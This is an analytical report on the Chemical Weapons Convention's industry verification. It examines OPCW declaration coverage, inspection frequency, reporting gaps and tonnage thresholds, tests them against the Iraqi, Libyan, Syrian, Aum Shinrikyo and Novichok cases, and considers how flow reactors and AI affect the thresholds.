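OCPFs make up 84 per cent of the declared sites. The 228 Schedule 2 sites below the inspection threshold are more than half of the 430 sites that governments declare but inspectors cannot routinely enter.

A high share of declared sites can be open to inspection even when the system covers the industry poorly. If governments raised every Schedule 2 declaration threshold to the inspection threshold, the share for Schedule 2 would rise from 50 to 100 per cent. Inspectors could visit no more sites than before, and the Secretariat would lose its information about the 228 sites that are now declared but not open to inspection.

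The number of separate sites is probably below 5,502, because a site that makes both a Schedule 3 chemical and unlisted chemicals is presumably counted in both rows.

The OPCW's report for 2023 also wrongly gives a total of 5,152 inspectable sites, although its figures for the four classes add up to 4,972. The number of inspectable sites actually rose by 100 in 2024, mostly because of OCPFs, but comparing the printed totals would give a fall of 80.

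The declared sites are in 80 countries. The other 113 members of the treaty have declared none. Many of them are small or have little chemical industry, but the count does not show whether a country has no relevant plants or its government has not looked for them.

### How often inspectors reach a site

At the 2024 rate of 137 visits a year, inspectors would need about 32 years to make as many visits as there are inspectable OCPFs (4,441). If every site had the same chance of a visit each year, regardless of earlier visits, a given site would have a 73 per cent chance of going ten years without one ((1 − 137/4,441)^10).

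The table applies the same calculation to the three large classes.

| Class | Average interval between visits | At least one visit in 2 years | In 5 years | In 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schedule 2 | 5.5 years | 33% | 64% | 87% |
| Schedule 3 | 37 years | 5% | 13% | 24% |
| OCPFs | 32 years | 6% | 15% | 27% |

If sites were drawn independently and with equal probability, 37 per cent of OCPFs would receive no visit in 32 years, even though that is the average interval between visits. Inspectors would return to some sites before reaching others.

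In the real draws, the A15 score, the preference for unvisited sites and the cap on each country all change a site's chances, so the draws are neither equal nor independent. The preference for unvisited sites makes only a modest difference. If inspectors never returned to an OCPF until they had seen all the others, they would reach 31 per cent of OCPFs in ten years instead of 27 per cent.

A site's location has a much larger effect on how often it is inspected. In Britain, inspectors made 40 visits to sites producing unlisted organic chemicals from 2016 to 2025, according to figures from the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. An average of 77 organisations a year declared such production, so the yearly rate was about 5 per cent, or one visit every 19 years. This rate is approximate because an organisation can have several sites, and some sites may have been below the inspection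 threshold. In a country with 1,200 sites, the cap would keep the rate below 2 per cent.

The global average of 3 per cent therefore describes few individual sites. It is still useful for judging how much inspection the OPCW's budget buys, because changing the selection method only moves visits between sites.

### The fall in inspections and the partial recovery

The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections each year from 2015 to 2019. The pandemic reduced the number to 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021. The number then rose to 160 in 2022, 196 in 2023 and 200 in both 2024 and 2025.

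From 2020 to 2025, inspectors carried out 528 fewer inspections than they would have at the earlier rate, or more than two years' work at 241 inspections a year. The number of inspectable OCPFs grew from the 4,278 that Gulay and Forman gave in 2015 to 4,441 at the end of 2024.

The pandemic no longer explains the lower number of inspections. The OPCW completed all 200 inspections budgeted for 2024. In 2023 it missed the same target by four, two at OCPFs and two at Schedule 3 sites, because of what it called "operational constraints outside the control of the Secretariat". Member states approve the budget, so the number of inspections now depends largely on how many they are willing to fund.

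The Secretariat has tried to get more from its budget by combining inspections into a single trip. It made 54 of these combined trips in 2024, up from 20 in 2020 and close to the 60 it made in 2019. Most stayed within one country. Combined trips save travel time but do not shorten the inspections themselves, so they allow only a limited number of extra visits.

Returning to 241 inspections a year would raise coverage only modestly. If all 41 additional visits went to OCPFs, inspectors would reach 4 per cent of them a year, and the average interval between inspections of the same site would fall from 32 to 25 years.

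Inspectors carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries between the treaty's entry into force and the end of August 2025, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025). This is slightly fewer than the number of sites now open to inspection. Many of the inspections were repeat visits, particularly at Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 sites, so a large number of the sites now open to inspection must never have been inspected.

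### What counts as a relevant plant

The share of relevant plants that governments declare depends on whether "relevant" has its narrow legal meaning, plants above a declaration threshold, or a broader one that includes any plant someone could use to make a chemical weapon. A small, versatile workshop that makes 20 tonnes of organic chemicals a year is relevant only in the broader sense, so its government breaks no rule by not declaring it.

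British figures give some idea of how much activity is below the thresholds. In 2025, nine organisations declared Schedule 2 activity above the thresholds and none declared Schedule 3 production. Another 253 organisations reported smaller amounts, or trade, for the national totals. These 253 include universities and traders as well as manufacturers, so most may have no plant that could make a weapon. But only a small minority of the organisations that handle scheduled chemicals in Britain operate sites that the OPCW can routinely inspect.

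The British figures also show why a fall in declarations is hard to interpret. The number of organisations declaring unlisted organic chemicals fell by 57 per cent, from 153 in 1998 to 66 in 2025. The annual totals do not show whether plants closed, merged or reduced their output, or whether officials became less successful at finding them. Britain's National Authority contacts about 350 organisations a year, so missed plants are a less likely explanation there than in a country without an established register.

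### Late and missing declarations

Late declarations are the easiest sign of incomplete reporting to count. For 2023, 76 of 102 governments reported on time, but both numbers include governments that had nothing to declare. Of the 88 states with something to declare, 68 were on time and 20 were late, according to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2023 and 2024* (2025). For 2024, 69 of 90 such states were on time, according to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). For 2025, 66 states with something to declare met the deadline of 31 March 2026.

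Even these figures overstate how many states submit everything on time. The OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025) explains that the Secretariat treats a state's whole submission as on time if any part of it arrives before the deadline. A government could file its Schedule 3 declaration in March and its list of OCPFs in July without being counted as late.

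Punctuality has improved over the long term, though unevenly. The number of states that missed the deadline reached 48 for the 2003 declarations and was still 39 for 2012. It fell to eight for 2018, then rose to 28 for 2019, whose declarations were due at the start of the pandemic. It has since been between 15 and 22.

A state that files its declaration late is not necessarily hiding anything. Belgium, which has a substantial chemical industry, filed its declaration for 2024 one day late, a delay with no practical effect. Kuwait filed almost a year late, on 30 March 2026, and a delay that long means the Secretariat must choose sites from old information. The largest chemical-producing countries, including China, the United States, India, Japan and Germany, all filed on time for 2024.

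Missing updates also seem to have little effect on the list of OCPFs. For 2023, 96.3 per cent of states with declarable OCPFs updated their lists at least partly, and the updates covered 99.5 per cent of the sites, all but about 23 worldwide. But the calculation includes only sites already on the list, so a plant that a government has never declared does not lower the percentage.

A missing declaration is harder to interpret than a late one, because states with nothing to declare do not have to say so, although some do voluntarily. For 2023, 91 of the 193 members submitted neither a declaration nor a statement that they had nothing to declare. Most of them probably had no relevant plants. Eight states had declared activities for 2022 but submitted nothing for 2023, and the Secretariat had to ask them whether those activities were still declarable. One member, Tonga, had still not made its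 initial declaration about industry by the end of 2024.

A mandatory annual statement from every member would remove some of this doubt with little effort. An official would at least have to take responsibility for the answer, though the statement would not show whether the official had checked. Small governments also already struggle with the existing paperwork.

### Trade figures that do not match

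Trade offers a partial check on declarations because the exporting and importing governments both report transfers. For 2023, states declared 1,613 transfers of Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals between members. Of these, 807 were above the declaration threshold, and the two governments' figures differed for 567 of them, or 70 per cent. The mismatches involved 89 countries. In 2022, the figures differed for 592 of 835 transfers, or 71 per cent.

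Reporting on Schedule 1 chemicals is much more consistent. The sending and receiving governments both notified and declared 28 of the 29 transfers in 2023, and only the receiving government reported the remaining transfer. Schedule 1 transfers are rare and governments notify the OPCW of each one separately, whereas the Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 figures combine a year of shipments by many companies.

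A mismatch rate of 70 per cent is better evidence about the quality of National Authorities' records than about the number of missing plants. An authority with no record of a 100-tonne import may also have an incomplete list of the companies that make or use such chemicals. The rate does not give the share of plants that are missing, because the importer in a disputed transfer may be a trader without a plant, and many disagreements have harmless causes.

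In 2023, 124 member states took part in transfers of Schedule 3 chemicals, but only 88 declared any activity. At least 36 countries therefore appear only in their trading partners' declarations. Some of them imported too little to have to declare it, and others may lack a system for collecting the figures.

This check does not work for OCPFs, because states do not report trade in unlisted chemicals. The OPCW therefore has the least outside information about missing plants in this class, which accounts for 84 per cent of the declared sites.

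### Missing laws and hidden plants

A government without the necessary law cannot compel companies to report. The OPCW reviewed legislation in the 24 states belonging to the United Nations conference on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction. It found comprehensive laws in 14, partial laws in five and none in five, two of which are outside the treaty. Eight of the group's 22 treaty members therefore lacked a complete legal basis for declarations. The region may not be typical, but the figures show that joining the treaty does not by itself create a working reporting system.

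Inspections can correct some errors on the list. In 2023 and 2024, inspectors found that five of the 265 OCPFs they visited were not subject to inspection. If the same rate applied everywhere, more than 80 of the 4,441 OCPFs listed as inspectable would be there by mistake. This estimate is rough because some sites are more likely to be selected for inspection than others. No equivalent estimate exists for plants missing from the list, because inspectors visit only sites that governments have declared.

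Governments may also omit sites deliberately. The Secretariat was never able to verify that Syria's declaration of its weapons programme was accurate and complete. The United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons* reports that Syria declared 26 sites, and that information given to the OPCW suggests more than 100 others may have been involved. These figures concern a weapons programme, so they cannot be used to estimate how many ordinary factories governments fail to declare, but they do show that a declaration can be badly incomplete when the government wants to conceal sites.

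A better estimate for ordinary industry would compare the OPCW's list with one compiled for another purpose, such as a register of environmental permits. Suppose a permit register named 120 plants above the thresholds, and 90 of them were also on the OPCW's list. The estimated coverage would be 75 per cent. This would probably be too high, because a company that deals properly with one regulator is likely to deal properly with another, so plants in the register would be more likely than others to appear on the OPCW's list.

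A permit might give a plant's location and main product but leave out other data the comparison needs, such as the plant's annual output or whether the product contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine. The OPCW's annual reports give the number of sites but not their names, so an outside researcher could not match the two lists from those reports alone.

### Whether the coverage is adequate

The coverage of OCPFs looks weak by the OPCW's own standard. The OPCW calls the treaty's verification system "robust and comprehensive" and describes verification as the process by which it "ensures" that member states comply, but annual visits to 3 per cent of OCPFs cannot ensure compliance at the rest.

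Britain's Department for Energy Security and Net Zero uses a more modest standard, describing routine inspections as a "confidence-building measure" that helps states show that they are meeting their obligations. A few inspections can serve that purpose reasonably well, even if inspectors don't reach most sites, because governments regularly open their factories to foreign officials, companies keep records in case of a visit, and the Secretariat learns where declarations are unclear.

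The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* nevertheless called on members to "strengthen and update the verification mechanism", including through the treaty's review conference in 2028. The statement was about verification in general and did not specify a rate of industry inspections.

In 2023, member states' consultations on industry included an item on the "current backlog" of Schedule 2 inspections. Inspectors visit these sites far more often than OCPFs, but the treaty also sets stricter requirements for Schedule 2 sites, including a first inspection within a fixed time. An inspection rate of 18 per cent can therefore be high compared with other classes and still too low to meet those requirements.

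Deterrence is the hardest standard to meet. If all sites of the same type were equally likely to be selected, a government that misused an OCPF for two years would have a 94 per cent chance of avoiding a routine inspection in that time. At a Schedule 2 site, the chance would be 67 per cent. Even if inspectors came, they might not notice the misuse. The remaining risk might still deter a cautious government, because discovery could bring sanctions or worse, but the inspection rate alone gives it little reason to expect discovery.

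Averages understate how much undeclared plants weaken deterrence. If governments declared only 90 per cent of relevant plants, the average chance of a visit in ten years would fall only from 27 to about 24 per cent, but the undeclared tenth would have no chance of a routine visit. A government planning to make weapons would have good reason to make them at an undeclared plant.

More inspections would not help with undeclared plants, and covering the declared ones would take much more inspector time. For the number of OCPF inspections over ten years to match the number of OCPFs now open to inspection, the OPCW would need to carry out about 444 a year, more than three times as many as in 2024. At about eight inspector-days each, these would take roughly 3,700 inspector-days a year, compared with 2,223 for all industry inspections in 2024.

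The present coverage seems defensible for a system meant to check the declarations of broadly honest governments, particularly at Schedule 2 sites. It is too limited to give much assurance that a determined government is not misusing an OCPF. Inspectors can routinely visit only declared plants, so spending on better national registers and on resolving trade mismatches may add more than spending the same amount on a few dozen extra visits.

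## Testing the thresholds against known chemical weapons programmes

Enough is known about the chemical weapons made by governments and one religious sect to test the thresholds against real cases. The test is whether the industrial rules would have led to a declaration if they had applied and been obeyed. A government that obeyed the whole Convention would have no weapons programme, so the assumption here is only that the weapons makers report their chemicals and quantities truthfully but lie about the purpose, and that their foreign suppliers' governments also report the exports.

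For most of the cases, this is a counterfactual, because the treaty did not yet bind the state concerned.

| Case | Production or use | Convention in force for the state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Iraq | 1981–1991 | 2009 |
| Libya | From the 1980s | 2004 |
| Syria | Before 2013, with attacks continuing afterwards | 2013 |
| Aum Shinrikyo, Japan | Attacks in 1994 and 1995 | 1997 |
| Novichok agents, Russia | Soviet development; attacks in 2018 and 2020 | 1997 |

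### Iraq

According to the United Nations' *Overview of the chemical weapon programme of Iraq* (2006), an Iraqi army laboratory began making grams to kilograms of agent in 1971. Iraq could have said it needed such amounts to test detectors and protective equipment. Under the Convention, it would still have had to declare the laboratory, because the Schedule 1 exemption for small amounts does not cover defence work. By the end of 1974, an institute under the security services was trying to make tens of kilograms. This was far below the Convention's national ceiling of one tonne, so inspectors would have had to judge whether the amount fitted a defensive purpose.

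Iraq began large-scale production in 1981, during its war with Iran. It later declared that it had made about 3,850 tonnes of mustard gas, tabun, sarin and VX by 1991. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up a commission, UNSCOM, to disarm Iraq. UNSCOM's *Status of the Verification of Iraq's Chemical Weapons Programme* gives a total of about 20,150 tonnes of key precursors that Iraq made or bought abroad.

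The total comes to about 118 tonnes of each chemical a year if it is spread evenly over nine years and the 19 precursors that UNSCOM names. The real amounts varied widely, and some of the chemicals are on Schedule 3 or on no Schedule, but Iraq would have exceeded both Schedule 2 thresholds for precursors by a wide margin.

Iraq ran the programme as the State Establishment for Pesticide Production. Pesticide plants use similar technology and raw materials to chemical weapons plants, and Iraqi farms needed pesticides. Under today's rules for unlisted chemicals, this cover would itself have attracted attention, because a large pesticide maker with PSF plants gets one of the highest A15 scores. Inspectors would still have had only a few days to find the diversion at a site with a plausible civil purpose.

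Reports from exporting states would have helped more. In the early 1980s Iraq could not make its own precursors or process equipment, and UNMOVIC, UNSCOM's successor, notes that no international controls then applied to trade in dual-use chemicals. Under the present rules, exporting states would have listed Iraq as a destination in their national totals. If Iraq had not been a member of the Convention, members could not have sold it Schedule 2 chemicals, and could have sold it Schedule 3 chemicals only with an end-use certificate from the Iraqi government.

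Trade records would have become less informative because, after 1988, Iraq started several projects to make critical precursors itself. The UN inspectors concluded that monitoring had to extend to parts of Iraq's petrochemical and mining industries, which the Schedules largely do not cover.

The programme became public because Iraq used the weapons against Iranian troops, which a UN team confirmed in 1984. Its full extent emerged only after Iraq's defeat in 1991, when inspectors from the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) gained powers that the OPCW's industry inspectors do not have. They searched for documents, questioned scientists, debriefed defectors, and compared Iraq's purchases with its former suppliers' records. According to the chronology CBW Events, Iraq gave them a handwritten list in 1994 of the letters of credit it had used for the programme's imports, which UNSCOM called a "major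 breakthrough".

Even with these powers, the inspectors needed years to uncover Iraq's work on VX. Iraq at first admitted only to laboratory research. After UNSCOM found evidence of more, Iraq declared in 1996 that it had made 3.9 tonnes. This was about a tenth of one per cent of its total agent output, yet nearly four times what the Convention lets a country hold. In 1997 inspectors identified another 275 tonnes of precursors that Iraq had kept.

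UNSCOM also tried a mass balance, on a far larger scale than at an ordinary Schedule 2 site. By Iraq's figures, production should have left 5,650 tonnes of precursors, but Iraq declared only 3,915 tonnes as remaining in January 1991. It attributed the 1,735-tonne gap to poor records, spillage and other losses. The missing amount was more than a thousand times the declaration threshold for a Schedule 2 precursor.

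The thresholds would therefore have required Iraq's programme to be declared. It is much less certain that inspectors would then have recognised it as a weapons programme.

### Libya

Libya's programme was much smaller, with tens of tonnes of mustard gas. That is still many times the national ceiling for Schedule 1 chemicals, and making it would have required quantities of precursors well above the Schedule 2 thresholds. If Libya had reported its figures truthfully, it would have had to declare its main plant, at Rabta.

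Libya claimed that its plant at Rabta made pharmaceuticals. In the late 1980s the United States publicly accused Libya of making chemical weapons there, and investigators in West Germany traced a German company's role in building the plant. Intelligence and a supplier's records exposed the site long before Libya renounced its weapons in December 2003 and joined the treaty in 2004.

Libya's first weapons declaration left out mustard gas, which the new authorities declared after the fall of Muammar Gaddafi in 2011. In 2024 the OPCW inspected two former weapons production facilities in Libya that had been converted to peaceful use, which shows that the same building can serve either purpose.

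### Syria

Syria joined the Convention in September 2013, about three weeks after sarin-filled rockets hit Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. It declared more than a thousand tonnes of chemicals, a quantity that would have exceeded the industrial thresholds as clearly as Iraq's did. The OPCW has verified the destruction of all the chemicals that left Syria in 2014 and of Syria's 27 declared production facilities.

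The long dispute that followed was about declarations under Article III, which requires a state to declare every chemical weapon it has. The treaty's rules in the OPCW's *A. Declarations* require the total quantity of each chemical, the coordinates of each storage facility, and an inventory that includes unfilled munitions. They set no minimum quantity, so a state must declare even a single empty bomb designed for chemical use. The thresholds discussed so far apply under Article VI, to chemicals that a state says it has for permitted purposes.

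Syria amended its weapons declaration 20 times. The amendments added a production facility, four research facilities, work on six more warfare agents and a substantial amount of munitions. At the end of 2024, 19 of the 26 issues the OPCW had raised about the declaration since 2014 were unresolved.

After the government of Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the new authorities let inspectors visit suspect sites and interview former weapons experts. In January 2026 the United Nations reported that at least two of the sites inspectors had visited might be declarable. By May the number had risen to at least four, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). Samples from barrels buried at one location contained chemical warfare agents.

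That month inspectors also found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several sites. *Syria says Assad-era chemical weapons remnants found* (Karabacak, 2026) reported that Syria put the total at 54 aerial bombs and 25 surface-to-surface munitions. The bombs resembled those from a 2017 attack in Hama, and the other munitions resembled those from Ghouta. Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's Director-General, said the find confirmed that the former government had withheld information, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*.

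Syria destroyed 42 of the bombs in August, the first such destruction since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). In November it announced the destruction of a first chemical missile under OPCW verification, Shatta reported for the Syrian state news agency in *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques* (2026).

The account of Syria's chemical weapons programme is still incomplete. In January 2026, Syria's army began investigating the disappearance of 75 undeclared cylinders from a site near Aleppo. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, doubts that a completely accurate declaration will ever be possible.

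A lower industrial threshold would not have revealed these weapons. The Assad government was already violating the requirement to declare chemical weapons in any quantity, and it is unlikely to have declared smaller industrial quantities truthfully.

In November 2018, OPCW inspectors detected a Schedule 2B chemical at Barzah, part of Syria's military research centre, and six years later they still had no adequate explanation. An ordinary company would not have to declare a site for a small amount of such a chemical, but this finding mattered because of Barzah's history. The inspectors were there only because the Executive Council had ordered special inspections twice a year, with access to every room.

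### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese religious sect Aum Shinrikyo made sarin in kilogram quantities. It released the agent in Matsumoto in June 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing about 20 people and injuring many more.

The sarin used in the sect's attacks did not require tonnes of precursor, so the Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 thresholds would probably not have triggered a declaration. The Schedule 1 rules do apply to kilograms of sarin, but they depend on the maker asking the state for approval. The sect also built a plant to make sarin by the tonne, but it never worked properly. A truthful forecast for that plant would have exceeded the Schedule 2 thresholds and required a declaration.

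Aum's purchases would have been harder to detect than Iraq's. The group bought chemicals through companies it controlled, and sales within Japan do not appear in any country's import or export figures.

Japanese police found traces of sarin's breakdown products near the sect's compound some months before the Tokyo attack, but Japan passed laws against making and possessing sarin only in April 1995, a few weeks after the attack. A national law covering any quantity, together with suppliers who reported odd orders, would have been more useful against such a group than a lower tonnage threshold. *Chemical Weapons Challenges Ahead* (van Ham, van der Meer and Ellahi, 2017) says the Convention's drafters concentrated on states and paid little attention to other groups that might obtain chemical weapons. The treaty reaches private groups mainly through the criminal laws it obliges its members to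 pass.

### Novichok agents

The Soviet Union developed the nerve agents known as Novichok in secret. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist from the programme, helped expose it in the Russian press in 1992, while negotiators in Geneva were finishing the Convention. Nobody has independently established how much the programme made, and Russia has never declared any of these agents.

In March 2018 attackers used a Novichok agent against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England. Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died that July after contact with the agent from a discarded perfume bottle. The UK government's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* blames Russian operatives for the attack and notes that a Novichok-family agent poisoned the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020. Russia denies involvement in either case.

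Unlike Iraq or Libya, Russia was already a member of the treaty when these attacks took place. In 2018 the Novichok agents were not on any Schedule; states added them to Schedule 1 in 2019. Under the industrial rules, they would have counted as PSF chemicals, which have a declaration threshold of 30 tonnes, several million times the few grams that a perfume bottle holds.

The British government also considers it highly likely that epibatidine, a toxin, killed Navalny in 2024. Epibatidine contains no phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, so a site that made it would be subject to the general threshold of 200 tonnes. The general purpose criterion bans such a weapon, but no threshold would lead a government to declare a supply meant for an assassination.

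### Tonnes, kilograms and grams

Iraq loaded about 3,300 tonnes of chemical agent into some 130,000 munitions, an average of about 25 kg each. At that rate, one tonne fills about 40 munitions, but Iraq reported using more than 101,000 in combat. A country that kept within the one-tonne ceiling could not have fought as Iraq did, which fits the view that negotiators had a militarily significant quantity in mind when they set it.

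The industrial thresholds are best suited to detecting a government that is building an arsenal with help from civil plants or foreign suppliers. Iraq, Libya and Syria all needed chemicals in amounts large enough for such a system to detect. Aum Shinrikyo killed and injured people in a large city with kilograms of sarin, and the attacks with Novichok agents needed only grams. Thresholds low enough to cover those amounts would apply to many laboratories and small firms, and people planning an attack would still not declare their chemicals.

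However, the evidence that exposed the three state programmes came from attacks, intelligence, suppliers and, in Syria, a change of government, rather than from scale alone. Industrial declarations could have added to this evidence by letting investigators compare declared quantities with suppliers' invoices or ask about missing entries.

### What challenge inspections were meant to add

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member state request a challenge inspection regardless of how many tonnes of chemicals a site handles, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours of receiving the request.

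Gade (2013), a former chief inspector at the OPCW, calls challenge inspection the most significant aspect of the treaty. No state is known to have used it. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) describes such a request as "uncharted territory".

The reluctance is understandable, because the requesting government makes a public accusation and may have to reveal how it knows about the site. If inspectors then find nothing, the accused government can claim to have been cleared. In Syria, member states relied instead on special missions, some of which the Assad government obstructed. In 2024 it was still refusing to deal with the team that identifies the perpetrators of attacks.

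Challenge inspection would have suited the Libyan case best, had the treaty applied in the 1980s. The United States had already publicly accused Libya over a specific plant, at Rabta, so requesting an inspection would have carried little further diplomatic risk. Inspectors could have looked for traces of agent there without first establishing how much the plant produced.

Syria after 2013 was a harder case. More than 100 undeclared locations are under suspicion, and a challenge inspection covers only the place named in the request. Such an inspection could have forced the old government to open a site, but another state would first have had to know which site to name. The finds of 2026 followed 32 visits by inspectors and the handover of more than 60,000 pages of documents, according to Syria's ambassador to the United Nations.

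Member states still want to be able to request a challenge inspection, and successive review conferences have asked the Secretariat to stay ready for one. The OPCW (2025) reported on its readiness that July. Its inspectors train in negotiating access, collecting evidence and interviewing witnesses, and some have already used these skills in Syria. But a state with a hidden plant has less reason to fear the procedure the longer governments leave it unused.

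## Small continuous reactors and the weakening of tonnage triggers

Iraq needed a large industrial complex to make its thousands of tonnes of agent. The thresholds suit a programme like that because they rest on the assumption that dangerous capacity means large, fixed plant with a high yearly output. Chemists can now make some products continuously in very small equipment, and some factories make medicines so potent that a year's output is far below the thresholds for unlisted chemicals. Both developments weaken the assumption, but more for some classes of chemical than for others.

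### What a tonnage threshold assumes

For Schedule 2, the concern is the listed chemical itself. Ten tonnes of a precursor could make a large amount of agent whether it passes through one big vessel or many small ones, so the threshold still makes sense when the equipment is smaller.

The thresholds for unlisted chemicals are more vulnerable because they use tonnage only as a proxy for versatile equipment. That proxy works only if such equipment usually has a high output.

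Yearly output is a doubtful guide to what even a conventional plant can make, because it depends on how long the equipment runs. A plant that can make ten kilograms of a PSF chemical an hour will make 87.6 tonnes if it runs all year, and its state must declare it. If the same plant runs for only 30 days, it makes 7.2 tonnes and falls below the 30-tonne threshold, although its equipment and its staff's skills are the same.

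### Making chemicals in a continuous flow

In batch production, workers fill a vessel, let the reaction finish and empty it. In flow chemistry, pumps push the ingredients continuously through a tube or channel, where they react, and the product runs out at the far end. A microreactor is a flow reactor with very narrow channels.

A batch vessel must be large to make a lot at once, whereas a flow reactor holds little at any moment and makes more by running longer. In an invented example, a vessel that yields 500 kg a batch makes ten tonnes in 20 batches, and a flow reactor that yields 2 kg an hour makes the same amount in 5,000 hours, or about seven months. An inspector could not infer the output of either from its size alone.

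Chemists have ordinary reasons to use flow reactors. The OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2018) notes that they reduce safety risks, because only a small amount of chemical reacts at one time, and that researchers increasingly use them to discover new chemicals. Users can connect the reactors in series or in parallel, and a linked set can make several medicines.

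The same report points out that industrial-scale continuous systems are typically large and dedicated to one product, so they exceed a tonnage threshold more readily than the small, adaptable ones.

Production could also fall below the thresholds without anyone hiding anything. The Board described processes in which microbes turn waste gases into chemical products, which might let companies produce at many scattered sites instead of a few central ones. Fifty sites that each made 150 tonnes of an unlisted chemical would make 7,500 tonnes altogether, but none would exceed the 200-tonne threshold.

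### Two decades of scientific advice

Concern about small-scale production dates from the early years of the treaty's inspections. Pearson's account of the 2002 workshop in Bratislava listed miniaturisation and new production technology among the potential risks to the inspection system, alongside pharmaceutical plants and unlisted chemicals. Earlier that year, chemists meeting in Bergen, Norway, had noted that highly flexible multipurpose plants were becoming more common worldwide. The participants in Bratislava wanted more flexible and more qualitative inspections, which would depend less on checking amounts.

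The Scientific Advisory Board reports on new science before each conference that reviews the treaty. In its 2012 report, it advised the Secretariat to improve its staff's technical knowledge as production technologies changed, but this advice did not include changing the tonnage thresholds.

The Board's working group on verification went further in the OPCW's *Verification* (2015), judging a plant's relevance by how easily someone could convert it to make scheduled chemicals. By that measure, insecticide and herbicide plants matter more than plants that make urea or methanol, whatever their tonnage. The group also recommended that the Board and the Industry Cluster examine the thresholds for sites making "highly relevant chemicals", because a growing number of producers made low volumes, particularly of potent medicines. None of its 18 recommendations mentioned flow reactors.

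The Director-General agreed with the group. In the OPCW's *The Impact of Developments in Science and Technology* (2015), he proposed that the Industry Cluster discuss the thresholds, that the OPCW's governing bodies decide on any change, and that the Board return to the subject in its report for the 2018 review conference. That October, the Board's chairperson, Timperley (2015), put the recommendation to the Industry Cluster in *Recommendations on verification from the Scientific Advisory Board (SAB)*.

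The 2018 report repeated that many facilities made relevant toxic chemicals in quantities below the declaration thresholds, and that the Board should address the thresholds for them, but it did not propose a figure. The Director-General had asked the Board for advice on this question three years earlier, after the Board raised it.

The 2018 report discussed flow reactors in some detail. The Board wrote that the use of microreactors to shrink a system for making warfare agents "remains of concern". It also suggested that the OPCW's laboratories might use flow systems themselves, for example to study how chemicals react and break down. But it made no recommendation on thresholds in that discussion. It argued for reviewing them because of potent medicines and the spread of biological production.

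Five years later, the Board had shifted its attention to artificial intelligence and 3D printing. The executive summary of the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2023) mentions chemical reactors only as something a 3D printer can make. The report's recommendations on chemicals, technology and verification include no change to the thresholds.

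The Board has since returned to both subjects. The agenda in one session report (OPCW, 2024) includes an item on the move "from batch to flow" in organic chemistry. A later session report (OPCW, 2025) lists topics for workshops, one of which would cover warfare agents, their precursors and other toxic chemicals. That workshop would give member states a scientific basis for their discussions about adapting the Schedules and about "declaration thresholds". The Board had first advised the staff to learn more, then called for a review of one class of threshold, and was now offering scientific support for talks on thresholds more generally, though it had still not recommended a number.

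### Artificial intelligence and the choice of what to count

In 2023 the Board advised the OPCW to watch how easily and quickly AI might help someone design new toxic chemicals, find ways to make them, and automate the work with laboratory robots. It also saw benefits from AI, including better verification and new treatments for people exposed to chemical weapons.

AI could make the Schedules a less reliable guide to which chemicals matter, whereas small reactors make it harder to judge a plant's capability from its output. States would at first treat a newly designed toxic chemical as unlisted, with a declaration threshold of 30 or 200 tonnes if it contained carbon. The Schedules also list precursors for production methods that governments knew about, so a new method might use chemicals that nobody has to report.

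The Schedules were already dated before AI became a concern. The Board observed that by 2018, every chemical then on Schedule 1 had been public knowledge for more than 35 years. Lowering the thresholds for listed chemicals would not cover unlisted ones.

The OPCW has treated AI mainly as a subject for research and discussion. According to its report for 2024, it launched a research challenge and held a conference on AI with Morocco in Rabat. The Executive Council also made emerging technologies a standing item on its agenda.

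### How much difference a small reactor makes

The Board pointed out that ordinary laboratory glassware is also small and easy to conceal. For small amounts, a microreactor therefore adds little to the problem of concealed production, which the thresholds never solved. The amount of sarin that Aum Shinrikyo used in its attacks was already far below the industrial tonnages.

A small reactor does not reduce the supplies needed to make larger amounts of a chemical. Making a tonne generally takes at least a tonne of ingredients, and someone has to buy, transport and store them. Purification and waste treatment also grow with output, so the whole operation may be much larger than the reactor. The Schedule 2 thresholds apply to the amount of a precursor that a plant consumes, whatever equipment it uses, and suppliers' export records still show where the precursor went.

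Small continuous reactors also present technical difficulties. Solids can block the channels, and leaks are a safety risk. The Board noted that anyone misusing the reactors would have to overcome these problems. The equipment must also resist corrosion by many of the relevant chemicals, and in 2018 the Board doubted how well printed parts would do so. By 2023 it reported that printers could use metals and chemically resistant plastics, and that the technology was becoming cheaper and easier to obtain. Corrosion may therefore be a weaker barrier in future.

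Cost and regulation slow the legitimate use of small continuous reactors. A drug company that changes how it makes an existing medicine has to validate the process again for its regulators, so the Board expected companies to introduce new methods mainly with new products. This helps in estimating how fast the equipment will spread through industry, but it is little help in judging a weapons programme, which would need no approval from a drug regulator.

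The skill required is harder to judge, because automation might reduce the need for an experienced chemist to set up a flow system and recognise when something has gone wrong. The Board thought this possibility worth monitoring but did not estimate how much expertise AI or robots could replace.

Together, these objections suggest that small reactors have so far weakened the thresholds for unlisted chemicals much more than those for precursors. Small reactors could also make a site harder to recognise from outside, which would be a problem for intelligence agencies and challenge inspectors whatever the tonnage.

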